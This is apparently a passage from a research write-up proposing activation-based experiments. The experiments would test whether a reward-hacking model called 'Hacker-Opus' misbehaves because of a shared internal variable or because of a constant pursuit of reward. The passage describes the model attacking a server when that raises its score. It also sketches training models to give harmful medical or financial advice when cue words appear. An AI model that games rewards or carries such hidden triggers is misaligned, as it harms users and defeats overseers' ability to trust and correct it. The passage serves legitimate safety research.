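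Hacker-Opus suggests a further possibility, that the internal variable hardly changes between situations even though the model's behaviour does. A model that always pursues a high score will attack a server when this raises its score and answer politely when it doesn't.

Measuring activations could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could use graded tasks to find an activation direction that separates Hacker-Opus from the version before the exploitable training, then measure that direction on the same requests without a grader. If the direction weakens without the grader, and adding it back causes misconduct, the prompt is probably setting a shared variable. If it stays equally strong, a constant pursuit of reward is more likely.

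Testing for separate habits requires at least two cues. For example, researchers could train one model to give bad medical advice to users who mention an exam, and bad financial advice to users who mention a deadline. They could then find a direction using one cue and check whether removing it also stops the misconduct that follows the other cue. Both datasets would need the same format, because otherwise the direction might fail to transfer only because the styles differ, as may have happened with insecure code.
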